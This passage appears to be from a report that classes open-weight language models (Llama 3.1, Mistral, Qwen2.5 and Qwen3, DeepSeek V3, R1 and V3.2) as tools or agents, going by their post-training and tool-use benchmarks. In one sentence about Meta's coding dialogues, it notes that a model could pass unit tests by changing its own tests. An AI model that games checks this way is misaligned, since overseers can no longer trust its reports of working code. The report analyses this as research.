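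The April 2024 Llama 3 models are harder to classify. They have the same five marks as Llama 2-Chat and broadly the same kind of post-training, but Meta's model card shows the 70B version solving 81.7% of the programming problems in HumanEval, against 25.6% for the 70B Llama 2. It would very probably do better at a terminal as well, but Meta published no multi-step test to show how much better, and AgentBench came out eight months before the model. Its classification as a tool is based on how Meta trained it, so a regulator who wanted to know whether it could be left alone with a terminal would have to test it in a loop.

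## Does training on tool calls make Llama 3.1, later Mistral models and Qwen2.5 agents?

All the results in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta's main paper on Llama 3, from July 2024, come from Llama 3.1, which Meta calls "Llama 3" throughout for brevity. Llama 3.1 has chat models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and the two smaller sizes match those of the April release. The paper's long account of tool training applies only to Llama 3.1, not to the April models.

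### How Meta taught Llama 3.1 to use tools

Meta trained the Llama 3.1 chat models to use Brave Search, a Python interpreter and Wolfram Alpha, which answers mathematical and scientific questions. It also designed a new message format that lets the model produce several messages in one turn, each with a header that shows whether it goes to the user or to the interpreter. The interpreter carries out all the tool calls, and developers can switch each tool on or off in the system prompt. Marker A is "yes" for Llama 3.1.

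Meta began the tool training with synthetic examples, prompting earlier versions of Llama 3 to write questions that needed a tool, such as questions about events after the training data ended. The model then wrote a call, software ran it, and the model wrote an answer from the output. Meta filtered out around 30% of these examples because the call would not run or the formatting was wrong. The multi-step examples used questions that needed at least two calls, and the model alternated between reasoning and calls in the style of ReAct.

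Meta then had human annotators judge the model's messages. Because an answer that uses tools may consist of several messages, they compared two candidates for the next message rather than two whole answers. They chose the better one, or edited one if both had major problems, and the conversation continued from there. They could not change what the tools returned. The annotators started with single requests, moved on to tool use within longer dialogues, and finished with multi-step tasks and data analysis. Some of their examples took more than three steps, and in some a tool call did not produce a satisfying answer. A model must read the result of a failed search to respond sensibly, so these examples are clearly multi-step and marker B is "yes".

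Meta also trained Llama 3.1 to answer simple questions without calling tools. It added easy arithmetic and general knowledge questions with direct answers to the training data, with the tools still listed in the system prompt.

A separate set of examples covered tools that the model had never seen. Meta collected real function calls and their definitions from the Stack, a large collection of public source code, and had Llama 3 write a user request to match each call. To call a new function, the model needs only the function's name, inputs and a short description. Some of these examples nest one call inside another, a case that the definition of "multi-step" does not cover. In `weather(city_of("Eiffel Tower"))`, the outer call depends on the result of the inner one, but it makes more sense to count the nested call as one step because the interpreter passes that result along and the model never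 reads it.

Some of the coding data came even closer to the repair of the failing test. Meta generated about a million dialogues in which Llama 3 solved a programming problem and software ran unit tests on the solution. If a test failed, the model received the error output and tried again. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but passed after a correction, though the model could also pass by changing its own tests to fit the code. Meta's software decided when to run the tests, so these dialogues don't count as tool use, but they probably taught the same habit of continuing after a result.

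The category "reasoning and tools" made up 21% of Llama 3.1's supervised training examples and 6% of its human comparisons, but Meta doesn't give separate figures for tools.

Marker C takes a little more care, because the annotators judged messages in dialogues with real tool results. Meta went through six rounds of post-training, each with supervised examples followed by direct preference optimization (DPO). For a conversation x with a preferred message a and a rejected message b, the basic form of DPO lowers

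−log σ(β · [log(π(a | x) / π₀(a | x)) − log(π(b | x) / π₀(b | x))])

where π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ is the probability under its starting version, and β, which Meta set to 0.1, limits how far the two drift apart. In a tool dialogue, x includes the earlier calls and their results. The model learns which message a person preferred at that point, and nothing in the formula depends on whether the whole task succeeded. An annotator might prefer a message because it will help three steps later, so a little information about outcomes may get in. But Meta describes every stage of post-training, and none rewards complete runs. Marker C is "no".

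Meta tried PPO, the algorithm it had used for Llama 2-Chat, but found that DPO needed less computation for large models and performed better.

### What Meta's tool scores measure

Meta tested Llama 3.1 on four sets of tool-use problems:

| Percentage correct | BFCL | Nexus | API-Bank | API-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.1 | 38.5 | 82.6 | 8.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 84.8 | 56.7 | 90.0 | 29.7 |
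| Llama 3.1 405B | 88.5 | 58.7 | 92.3 | 35.3 |
| GPT-4o | 80.5 | 56.1 | 91.3 | 41.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 90.2 | 45.7 | 92.6 | 60.0 |

Meta presents all four benchmarks as tests of function calling, which means writing the correct call when given a request and a description of the available functions. The best-scoring model varies by benchmark. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was far ahead of the largest Llama on API-Bench but 13 points behind it on Nexus.

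They are also weak evidence of how well a model handles longer tasks. The first two versions of BFCL, the Berkeley leaderboard, had only single-turn problems, according to *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The third version added problems with several turns, but Meta's paper predates it. Models with similar scores on an early version can differ widely on longer tasks. In scores that Yu and colleagues gathered from several places, GLM-4.5, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3 score 81.7, 80.8 and 79.9 on version 2, but 65.6, 48.8 and 33.0 on version 3.

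Meta also asked people to compare the 405B model with GPT-4o on 2,000 requests that involved running code, drawing plots or working with uploaded files. They preferred Llama for code and plots, and GPT-4o for files. These requests are more like real work than isolated function calls, but the comparison doesn't show how many steps either model could manage. Marker E is "no" for Llama 3.1.

### How function calling came to Mistral AI's models

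Mistral AI added function calling with much less explanation. Its *Model Card for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3* lists a larger vocabulary, a new tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and support for function calling as the changes from version 0.2. The card's example offers the model a weather function and asks about the weather in Paris. The model has to fill in the city and infer from it whether to use Celsius or Fahrenheit. The script prints the resulting call and ends without returning a weather report to the model. Mistral AI still calls the model a "quick demonstration".

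Mixtral changed in a similar way between 8x7B and 8x22B, although the names differ only in size. Mistral AI's April 2024 announcement, *Cheaper, Better, Faster, Stronger*, calls the larger model "natively capable of function calling". The company's *Model Card for Mixtral-8x22B-Instruct-v0.1* repeats the Paris example and documents special tokens that mark the available tools, the calls and the results. Each call also needs a nine-character identifier, which must appear with its result. The format therefore works in an agent loop.

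The new tokens are indirect evidence of training, because a new token means nothing to a model until training gives it a use. The example for Mistral 7B v0.3 uses the same version of the tokenizer, so Mistral AI almost certainly trained both models on at least some tool calls. Mistral AI doesn't say whether any of the training examples went beyond a single call, or whether it used reinforcement learning.

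Mistral AI's own list of downloads, *Model weights*, shows why marker A shouldn't rest on a feature label. It lists function calling for Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 and not for v0.2 or Mixtral 8x7B, as expected. But it also omits function calling for Mixtral 8x22B Instruct, although the announcement and the model card both describe it, and lists it for two base models, Mistral Small 2501 and 2503, which had no post-training.

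The same list gives Mixtral 8x22B Instruct two version numbers, v0.1 and v0.3, but only one download and one checksum (a short code computed from a file's contents), so both versions have the same weights and count as one release. Ajibode and colleagues found the reverse in many weight files, which changed while their names stayed the same.

From Mistral Nemo in July 2024 to the end of the list a year later, every general-purpose chat model from Mistral AI has the function-calling label. The models without it are specialists, such as Mathstral for mathematics and Magistral for reasoning. So for Mistral AI's models after mid-2024, the broad rule does little more than separate general models from some specialist ones.

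There is a stronger case for calling Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters, an agent. It came out the day after Llama 3.1 405B, and its licence allows only research and other non-commercial use of the weights, as the programmer Simon Willison notes in *Mistral Large 2*. The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, reported that the model was trained on both parallel and sequential function calls. "Sequential" probably means that each call depends on the last, which would make this multi-step training, but it could also describe unrelated calls made one after the other. Microsoft's catalogue entry, *Mistral Large (2407)*, describes the model as "Agent-centric", which suggests a "yes" on marker D.

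Both accounts are second-hand, so its classification is less certain than that of Llama 3.1. For the November 2024 update, Mistral AI's *Model Card for Mistral-Large-Instruct-2411* claims "much improved function calling capabilities". That could mean more accurate single calls, better performance over several steps, or both.

### What Alibaba disclosed about Qwen2.5

Alibaba's Qwen team published much more about post-training than Mistral AI did, but hardly anything about tools. Its *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) covers open-weight chat models in seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The team went from 3 to 22 control tokens, which mark the structure of a conversation, and set aside two of them for tools. The team also claims "easier tool use" than in Qwen2. Marker A is "yes" because of this evidence and the tool-call template described in LM Studio's guide.

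Qwen2.5's post-training started with more than a million supervised examples. The Qwen2.5 Technical Report describes work on long answers, mathematics, coding, following instructions, structured data such as tables, logical reasoning, transfer between languages, and varied system prompts. It does not list tool use among these areas. Several agents, each specialising in a programming language, worked together to write pairs of requests and responses for the coding data, and a sandbox ran the code to check it. This use of agents to produce data does not show that Qwen2.5 itself was trained to work in a loop.

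The next stage was DPO on about 150,000 pairs of answers, mostly to problems in mathematics, coding, logic and instruction following. In each pair, the preferred answer had passed the team's checks and the rejected one had failed them.

The last stage used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same request. The model wrote eight answers, and a scoring function trained on preferences gave each a reward r for qualities such as truthfulness, helpfulness and conciseness. In the standard form of GRPO, the training signal for answer i is

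Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the eight rewards) / (standard deviation of the eight rewards)

so the model becomes more likely to write answers that beat its own average. The team calls this stage "online" reinforcement learning. That means the model writes fresh answers during training, and doesn't imply any connection to the internet or to tools. Each answer gets a single score, so this is again one-step reinforcement learning (T = 1). The team describes all the stages, and marker C is "no".

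Marker B is harder to settle. The two tool tokens and the claim of easier tool use suggest that some of the million examples contained tool calls, but there is no way to tell whether any of those examples were multi-step. None of the 13 benchmarks used to compare the 72B chat model with its rivals tests tool use.

Qwen2.5-VL, a version that also accepts images, should be marked separately. Alibaba promoted it at its release in January 2025 as a visual agent that could operate computers and phones. Marker D is therefore "yes" for this model but not for the text models, which were promoted for their knowledge, coding and mathematics. Its class still depends on how Alibaba trained it to click and type.

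### How the rules split these releases

| Release | A: format | B: tool examples | C: environment RL | Broad rule | Middle rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 70B and 405B Instruct | yes | multi-step | no | agentic | agentic | tool |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | yes | unknown | unknown | agentic | unsettled | unsettled |
| Mixtral-8x22B-Instruct-v0.1 | yes | unknown | unknown | agentic | unsettled | unsettled |
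| Mistral Large 2 | yes | probably multi-step | unknown | agentic | probably agentic | unsettled |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct, 0.5B to 72B | yes | unknown | no | agentic | unsettled | tool |

Every release in the table is borderline because it is agentic under the broad rule but not known to be agentic under the strict rule.

Under the middle rule, Mistral 7B v0.3 and Qwen2.5 probably belong in the tool class. Mistral 7B v0.3's "quick demonstration" label again makes elaborate training unlikely, and the Qwen team would have had good reason to include any multi-step tool training in such a detailed list. Mixtral 8x22B is harder to classify because Mistral AI advertised function calling as one of its main strengths. Anyone who assumes that unreported training didn't happen would put all three in the tool class.

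These entries in the table partly reflect how much each company disclosed. Llama 3.1 is agentic under the middle rule because Meta described its annotation process message by message. Mistral AI may have used a similar process for Mixtral 8x22B and left it out of a short announcement.

The marks for Llama 3.1 don't automatically apply to Llama 3.2 and 3.3, which Meta released later in 2024. Both are probably agentic under the middle rule, because Meta is unlikely to have dropped its multi-step tool data within a few months. But Meta's July paper can't confirm this, or rule out that Meta later added environment RL.

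### Single calls and longer tasks

A model can be good at writing calls and still fail at tasks that require several of them. Yu and colleagues tested this with 256 dialogues modelled on real users' behaviour, each containing four tasks. Some tasks needed one call, some several, some a request for missing information, and some no tool. Human experts checked every correct call, and the scoring accepted any valid order. A dialogue counted as a success only if the model got all four tasks right.

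| Percentage correct | One call | Several calls | No tool needed | All tasks | Full sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Thinking | 56.6 | 40.2 | 94.9 | 61.0 | 14.5 |
| GLM-4.5 | 57.8 | 40.6 | 81.3 | 56.1 | 12.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 54.3 | 34.0 | 86.7 | 53.7 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 59.0 | 32.0 | 82.8 | 52.1 | 6.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 53.9 | 38.7 | 82.8 | 53.0 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 23.8 | 4.7 | 82.0 | 31.4 | 0.8 |
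| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.5 | 0.0 | 52.7 | 14.1 | 0.0 |

Llama 3.3 70B got 14.1% of the tasks right and completed no full session, probably because something went wrong with the call format or the set-up. It failed 247 of the 256 tasks that needed only one call, so its low score is very weak evidence about its ability to sustain a long session. A Qwen model with less than a hundredth of its parameters did much better, and Llama 3.1 70B had scored 84.8% on Meta's version of BFCL. Yu and colleagues ran models that had no official online service through a standard software library, using each model's own chat template, and a mismatch there could spoil nearly every call.

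Qwen2.5 72B is better evidence. It got 59% of the single-call tasks right but only 32% of those with several calls. Its accuracy also fell from 71% on the first task in a dialogue to 41% on the fourth, as later requests depended more on the earlier dialogue.

The low session scores are less informative than they look. A model that gets 52% of tasks right would complete all four tasks in a session about 7% of the time (0.52⁴), even if its failures were unrelated. Qwen2.5 72B completed 6.3% of sessions. The same calculation gives 14% for Gemini 2.0 Thinking, which had the best session score of the 57 models, and that is almost exactly its result.

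Results for tasks with several calls also need care, because a model can make some of those calls in parallel. About six in ten of these tasks, calculated from the published percentages, were purely parallel and would count as one step under the rules used here. Tasks that combined parallel and dependent calls were much harder. A Mistral Large model, whose version Yu and colleagues don't specify, got 48% of the parallel tasks right and 17% of the mixed ones. Kimi K2 scored 46% and 15%, and no model in the main comparison got more than 25% of the mixed tasks right.

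Training on single calls doesn't guarantee success on tasks with dependent steps, but these results don't show that agent training solves the problem either. Qwen2.5 32B beat Kimi K2, which Moonshot AI built for agent work, on tasks with several calls. The tasks averaged only 1.92 steps with tools, which may be too few to show the benefits of training on long runs.

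## Where do DeepSeek V3, R1 and their updates fall?

DeepSeek R1 works on a hard question by trying one approach, checking the result, and sometimes going back to try another. It does all this inside a single answer, though the process looks a lot like an agent's behaviour. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and built it on DeepSeek V3, released the month before. Both models changed class over the following year as DeepSeek updated them.

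### How DeepSeek trained R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the training, which began with R1-Zero, a version that used no supervised examples. DeepSeek gave V3's base model problems with checkable answers and applied GRPO, the method Alibaba had used for Qwen2.5. Two simple rules determined the reward. The first checked the final answer by comparing it with a known result or, for programs, by running test cases. The second checked that the model had put its working between a pair of tags.

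Although neither rule rewarded length, longer working led to more correct answers, so the training favoured it and the average answer kept getting longer. R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. While solving one equation, an intermediate version stopped, wrote "Wait, wait" and went back to the beginning.

R1-Zero's working was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages:

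1. supervised training of the base model on thousands of long, readable solutions;
2. the same kind of reinforcement learning as for R1-Zero, with an extra reward for keeping the working in one language;
3. supervised training of the base model again, this time on about 600,000 reasoning examples, mostly from the stage 2 model, and 200,000 others, such as writing and factual answers;
4. more reinforcement learning, with rules for checkable problems and scoring functions trained on human preferences for the rest.

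None of these stages gave the model anything to act on, so marker C is "no". For a programming problem, the compiler ran the tests after the model had finished, and the result went into the reward without the model reading it.

### What DeepSeek wrote about R1 and tools

The first version of *DeepSeek-R1* says that R1 falls short of V3 at function calling, which implies that R1 could write a function call, only less well. A later version says that R1 "cannot leverage tools, such as search engines and calculators". Both versions describe the same weights, and the later statement is clearer, so markers A and B are also "no". Based on DeepSeek's own account, R1 is a tool under all three rules.

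The marks for A and B are less certain than the mark for C. The makers of llama.cpp list R1 among the models with a native tool-call format, so its chat template may well have a place for tools. DeepSeek also took some of the 200,000 other examples from V3's training data, which might have included function calls. Counting either of these would make R1 agentic under the broad rule. But DeepSeek says R1 can't use the tool-call format, so the format is poor evidence that DeepSeek expected anyone to use it.

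DeepSeek also says it did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because of "the long evaluation times". Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, and checking a bug fix can mean running a whole project's tests, which takes far longer than checking a sum. This limited R1's training for agent work, but DeepSeek planned to run these evaluations in the background in future versions so that they would not hold up training.

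### DeepSeek V3 and the fixed repair pipeline

The evidence on V3's own tool support is indirect. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes 1.5 million supervised examples covering mathematics, competition programming, logic puzzles, creative writing, role-play and simple questions, with no mention of tool use. The reinforcement learning that followed scored one answer at a time, so marker C is "no". Yet DeepSeek said R1 was worse than V3 at function calling, and a DeepSeek model card from March 2025 mentions fixing function-calling issues in earlier versions of V3. The original V3 must therefore have had some way of making calls, so marker A is probably "yes". Marker B is unknown.

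V3 also solved 42.0% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from software projects on GitHub. R1 solved 49.2%, and R1-Zero 43.2%. These tasks resemble agent work such as the repair of the failing test, but DeepSeek ran them with Agentless, a program by Xia and colleagues that takes the model through a fixed series of requests. It first prompts the model for the files likely to contain the fault, then for the likely parts of those files, and then for several candidate fixes. The program itself chooses among the candidates, partly by running tests.

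In an agent loop, the model decides what to read, when to run the tests and when to stop. Agentless hard-codes those decisions, so a good score shows that the model can locate a fault and write a fix when asked, but not that it can choose its next step, recover from a failed command or keep track of a task over thirty steps. Marker E is therefore "no" for V3 and R1.

R1-0528, the May 2025 update of R1, solved 57.6% of the issues with Agentless, according to NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-R1-0528*, a catalogue page that reproduces DeepSeek's results. It solved 44.6% in DeepSeek's own agent loop. The two set-ups surely differed in other ways too, but a 13-point drop is a good reason not to treat a pipeline score as an agent score.

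V3's score with a pipeline still matters to a regulator, because the Agentless pipeline needs no person between the bug report and the finished fix. Someone with V3's weights could leave Agentless running unattended, which counts towards directness of impact on Chan and colleagues' list. But the plan comes from the pipeline rather than from V3, and the pipeline can only repair software.

### Should reasoning be a marker?

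Even the broad rule classifies R1 as a tool, yet it classifies Mistral 7B v0.3, which has about a hundredth of R1's parameters, as agentic because it has a documented call format. This result is awkward because R1 solved 79.8% of AIME 2024 and could plan, check and backtrack. Someone worried about what people could build from a downloaded model would surely worry more about R1.

Reasoning could reasonably be added as a sixth marker. R1's training rewarded long-term planning, one of Chan and colleagues' four features of agency, because an early choice of method affects the rest of the answer. The formal definition of environment RL could also be read to cover R1's training. R1's answer is usually treated as one action, with T = 1, but each token could instead be treated as an action aₜ and the text so far as the state sₜ. R1's training would then have thousands of steps, with a reward at the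 end.

What separates the two cases is how the state changes. If + means adding text to the end, then

reasoning alone: sₜ₊₁ = sₜ + aₜ

environment RL: sₜ₊₁ = sₜ + aₜ + oₜ

where oₜ is whatever the environment sends back, which is often nothing until the model completes a call. In R1's training, the text after the prompt contained only what the model itself had written. R1 could discover that it had made a mistake in algebra. It could never discover that a file was missing or that a search had found nothing, and much of an agent's work consists of dealing with such surprises.

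Some of DeepSeek's own results support keeping the two apart. The model card that DeepSeek published for V3.1, the next major update, compares three releases on competition programming, which takes one answer, and on two kinds of agent task:

| Percentage solved | Competition programming | Bug repair in an agent loop | Terminal tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3-0324 (no long reasoning) | 43.0 | 45.4 | 13.3 |
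| R1-0528 (long reasoning) | 73.3 | 44.6 | 5.7 |
| V3.1 with reasoning off | 56.4 | 66.0 | 31.3 |

R1-0528 scored 30 points higher than V3-0324 on writing a program in one go, but it had no advantage at repairing bugs in an agent loop and did worse at terminal work. V3.1, which had extra training for agent tasks, beat both models at bug repair and terminal work even with its reasoning switched off.

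In an outside test, by contrast, the reasoning model did nearly as well as the one with agent training. *RLCascadeRouter* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on choosing between models automatically, gives scores on τ²-bench, the simulated customer-service test. V3-0324 got 7.1%, R1-0528 got 34.5%, and V3.1-Terminus, a revision of V3.1, got 41.7%. The percentages fit a test of 84 tasks, which would mean the models completed 6, 29 and 35. But a chat version of GPT-5 scored zero on the same test, so V3-0324's low score might also come from the set-up.

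Reasoning seems to help most when the developer has trained the model to combine it with tools. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that turning reasoning on raised the later model V3.2's score on a harder set of terminal tasks from 37.1% to 46.4%, and its score on bug repair by one point. DeepSeek also found that R1's set-up discarded the model's reasoning whenever a new message arrived. This does little harm in a chat, but when the model is using tools, it has to reason through the whole problem again after every tool result. For V3.2, DeepSeek kept the reasoning until the user sent a new message.

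A reasoning marker would also be hard to apply. V3.1 has one set of weights with a reasoning mode that users switch on through the chat template, so whether the marker applied would depend on a setting. The marker would also have to cover small models trained to copy R1's reasoning, including one with 1.5 billion parameters. On balance, it is better to record long reasoning as a sign of ability, like the test scores under marker E, than to use it to decide a model's class. R1 then remains a tool, so a search for dangerous models that uses the broad rule will leave it out.

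### The updates of 2025

DeepSeek's first two updates brought tool use to both the V3 and R1 lines, with little explanation. DeepSeek released V3-0324 in March 2025 and announced "Smarter tool-use capabilities" for it. The model card lists more accurate function calling, which probably means better single calls but doesn't settle marker B. The short announcement doesn't settle marker C either.

R1-0528 followed in May, four months after R1, which could not use tools. In its release note, DeepSeek says the new model supports function calling. DeepSeek also reported scores of 37.0% on the multi-turn part of the Berkeley leaderboard, and 53.5% and 63.9% on the airline and retail parts of τ-bench. These tests require working calls, so the evidence for marker A is stronger than a feature label alone, which Mistral AI's inconsistent list showed to be weak evidence. Markers A and E are "yes". How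 DeepSeek taught R1-0528 to make calls remains unknown, so neither the middle rule nor the strict rule can sort it.

V3.1, from August 2025, merged the V3 and R1 lines into one model. Its model card gives the full tool-call format, including where the list of tools goes and how to write several calls in a row. DeepSeek also published sample trajectories for a coding agent and a search agent with it. Its release note credits post-training for improvements in "multi-step agent tasks". On BrowseComp, a set of questions that need persistent web searching, R1-0528 answered 8.9% when DeepSeek ran it through a predefined search workflow. V3.1, which could call the search tool over several turns, answered 30.0%.

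DeepSeek did not say in August whether this post-training included environment RL. *DeepSeek-V3.2* later reported that an experimental model, V3.2-Exp, had reinforcement learning in search and code environments, and that V3.1-Terminus had an "identical post-training strategy". The second remark comes from a comparison of the two models meant to show the effect of a new attention mechanism, which would make little sense if their training had differed much. Marker C is therefore very probably "yes" for V3.1-Terminus.

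The original V3.1 is probably an agent too. In the model card for V3.1-Terminus, DeepSeek describes "further optimizing" the same coding and search agents, and the bug-repair score rose only from 66.0% to 68.4% between the two versions.

### How DeepSeek built V3.2's environments

DeepSeek explicitly trained V3.2, released in December 2025, for agent work. It first used reinforcement learning to train separate specialist models, including one each for agentic coding, agentic search and general agent tasks. These specialists produced training examples for the final model, which then went through a single stage of reinforcement learning that mixed reasoning, agent work and human preferences. For agent tasks, the reward depended mainly on whether the outcome passed rule-based checks.

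DeepSeek lists about 85,000 agent tasks:

| Kind of task | Number | Environment | Source of the instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the web | 50,275 | real | synthetic |
| Fixing software | 24,667 | real | taken from the internet |
| Solving problems by running code | 5,908 | real | taken from the internet |
| General tasks | 4,417 | synthetic | synthetic |

The software tasks came from millions of pairs of bug reports and fixes on GitHub. An agent running on V3.2 installed each project and its dependencies. DeepSeek kept the resulting environment only if the known fix made at least one failing test pass and broke no passing tests. This automation removed much of the obstacle that had kept R1 out of software engineering.

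The search tasks started from obscure people, places or things. One agent explored the web and wrote a question and its answer, and several others then tried to answer the question. DeepSeek kept the question if a checking agent confirmed the intended answer and found all the other agents' answers wrong.

The general tasks are the most unusual, because DeepSeek had an agent build the environments as well. Given a category such as trip planning, the agent collected data from the internet into a database and wrote a set of functions to serve as tools. It then invented a simple task and wrote one program to solve it and another to check the solution. The solving program could get data from the database only through the tools. If its answer failed the check, the agent revised one program or the other. The agent then made the task harder step by step, adding tools when the task required them.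 Finally, DeepSeek discarded every task that V3.2 failed in all 100 attempts, which left 1,827 environments.

In the published example, a traveller wants a three-day trip from Hangzhou without visiting any city, hotel, restaurant or attraction twice. The limits on meals and tickets for the second day depend on the price of that night's hotel. Finding a plan that fits takes many queries, but a short program can check a finished plan. On a sample of 50 such tasks, V3.2-Exp succeeded 12% of the time and GPT-5, the best commercial model, succeeded 62% of the time.

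V3.2 scored 63.8% on the airline tasks in τ²-bench, 81.1% on retail and 96.2% on telecom. DeepSeek says that the benchmark's environments and tools did not appear in the reinforcement learning, so the scores are better evidence of a general ability than success with familiar tools would be. However, V3.2 also played the customer, and a different simulated customer might have been harder to deal with. The scores also can't safely be compared with those of R1-0528, which took an older version of the test with GPT-4.1 as the customer.

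A separate experiment gives firmer support. DeepSeek took V3.2 after supervised training and applied reinforcement learning only on the synthetic general tasks, with reasoning switched off. Its scores rose substantially on τ²-bench and two other tool-use tests. V3.2-Exp, which was trained in search and code environments, showed no such improvement. Marker C is limited because it gives V3.1-Terminus and V3.2 the same mark, even though the training behind that mark differed in range and this difference affected how well the models used unfamiliar tools.

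### One name, several classes

| Release | A: format | B: tool examples | C: environment RL | Broad rule | Middle rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 (December 2024) | probably yes | unknown | no | probably agentic | unsettled | tool |
| R1 (January 2025) | no | no | no | tool | tool | tool |
| V3-0324 (March 2025) | yes | unknown | unknown | agentic | unsettled | unsettled |
| R1-0528 (May 2025) | yes | unknown | unknown | agentic | unsettled | unsettled |
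| V3.1 (August 2025) | yes | probably multi-step | probably yes | agentic | probably agentic | probably agentic |
| V3.2 (December 2025) | yes | multi-step | yes | agentic | agentic | agentic |

The name "DeepSeek V3" thus covers both a model that is a tool under the strict rule and one, released within a year, that is agentic under all three rules. With R1 included, DeepSeek's releases run from one end of the classification to the other. The architecture hardly changed in that time. According to *Assembly of Experts* (2025), DeepSeek had released six models on V3's design by the end of May 2025, each with 671 billion parameters, with 37 billion active for any token. V3.1 has the same structure, and V3.2 differs from it only in its attention mechanism.

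Even the label "V3.2" covers models in different categories. V3.2 itself is an agent, but DeepSeek also made a variant, V3.2-Speciale, which it says it trained exclusively on reasoning data. Marker C is therefore "no" for Speciale, and the strict rule makes it a tool.

When V3.1 came out, the names "deepseek-chat" and "deepseek-reasoner" on DeepSeek's online service became V3.1's two modes, so customers did not have to choose between releases. People who had downloaded R1 still had it, so the models in circulation now include DeepSeek models of every class. DeepSeek has since added V4.

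### The models distilled from R1

DeepSeek published six smaller models alongside R1, with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters. It made them by training existing Qwen2.5 and Llama models on the 800,000 examples from R1's third stage, with no reinforcement learning. The method worked very well for mathematics. The 32B version solved 72.6% of AIME 2024, against 47.0% for a model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained with reinforcement learning instead. Since R1 had no agent training, its answers could pass on a habit of long reasoning but no practice in reading tool results. (A teacher with agent training is a different matter, and some Qwen3 models had one.)

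Five of the six started from models without ordinary chat training and are tools under the same assumptions as R1. The 70B version started from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which Meta had probably trained on multi-step tool use. DeepSeek then trained it further on mostly reasoning data. The 70B version is probably agentic under the middle rule if a derivative keeps its parent's marks, but a tool if only the last round of training counts. The first reading seems more consistent, because the marks describe what makers did to the weights, and that includes Meta's training. This classification doesn't measure how much of the tool-use training survived.

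## Does the whole Qwen3 family belong in one class?

In April 2025, Alibaba's Qwen team released eight Qwen3 chat models, ranging from 0.6 to 235 billion parameters. Only the two largest appear to have gone through environment RL. The other six learned by imitating them. As written, the strict rule classes those six as tools, but whether it should is less clear. Later that year, the team also released a coding agent with 480 billion parameters under the Qwen3 name.

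### Four stages of post-training

*Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how the team trained the largest models after base training:

1. supervised training on long worked solutions to problems in mathematics, code, logic and science;
2. reinforcement learning with GRPO on 3,995 problems with checkable answers;
3. supervised training on a mix of answers with long reasoning and answers without it, so that one model can give either;
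4. reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task, including following instructions, keeping to a format and using tools.

The first two stages resemble DeepSeek's recipe for R1. Stage 2 raised the 235B model's score on AIME 2024 from 70.1% to 85.1%, but each answer got one score and the model had no environment to act in. The team's list of tasks covered by the stage 3 answers without reasoning ranges from coding to role-play but omits tool use.

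For Stage 4, by contrast, the team says under the heading "Agent Ability" that it let the model go through "complete multi-turn interaction cycles with real environment execution feedback" to make it better at long tasks. That is barely enough for a "yes" on marker C, because the passage is only two sentences long and omits the names of the tools, the number of tasks and the length of the runs. The team used three kinds of reward in this stage (fixed rules, comparison with a reference answer, and a scoring function trained on human preferences) and doesn't say which applied to tool use. If it rewarded only the format of each call, marker C should be "no", but the stated aim of better "long-horizon decision-making" makes a reward for outcomes more likely.

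By elimination, the 32B and 235B-A22B models went through this stage. The report says the "flagship models" went through all four stages, without listing them, and names six models that had distillation instead: 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B and 30B-A3B (30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active for any token). The text of Qwen's launch announcement describes the four stages without separating the sizes, so someone who read only that would probably give all eight models the same marks.

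Syed and Yasaei tentatively counted Qwen3 235B as a general model. Judging by its training, the April version is agentic under all three rules.

### Tool scores before and after environment RL

The Qwen team tested the 32B model after each of the last three stages, with its reasoning switched on ("thinking") and off:

| Qwen3-32B | Stage 2, thinking | Stage 3, thinking | Stage 3, off | Stage 4, thinking | Stage 4, off |
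|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL, version 3 | 69.0 | 68.4 | 61.5 | 70.3 | 63.0 |
| Qwen's own tool-use test | 63.3 | 70.4 | 73.2 | 85.5 | 86.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 83.8 | 81.9 | 28.5 | 81.4 | 31.0 |

Stage 4, which included environment RL, added 13 to 15 points on the Qwen team's own test and less than 2 on the Berkeley leaderboard. The team's test includes multi-step tasks, but the score is based on whether the model recognised what the user wanted, formatted the call correctly and filled in the right arguments, so it measures the reliability of the calls more than whether the task was completed. Stage 4 also trained the model to follow instructions and formats, which could account for much of the gain.

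The Berkeley result is odder, because the model scored 69.0 before the team, by its own account, had trained it to use tools. Most of that ability must have come from elsewhere, perhaps from unreported tool-call examples in the base training. Qwen2.5 72B, which had no environment RL, scored 63.4 on the same test, slightly more than Qwen3-32B with its reasoning off. An overall Berkeley score therefore doesn't show whether a model has been through environment RL.

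### How the smaller models learned

Distillation trains a small "student" model to reproduce the behaviour of a larger "teacher". The Qwen team did it in two steps. The student first trained on answers that the teachers had written, with and without reasoning. Then the student wrote its own answers, and training moved its probabilities for each next token towards those of Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B. For a prompt x and a student's answer y, a usual form of the quantity to be lowered is

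Σₜ D_KL(π_student(· | x, y before t) ‖ π_teacher(· | x, y before t))

where D_KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The student gets a correction at every token, but nothing in the sum depends on whether the answer was right or the task succeeded.

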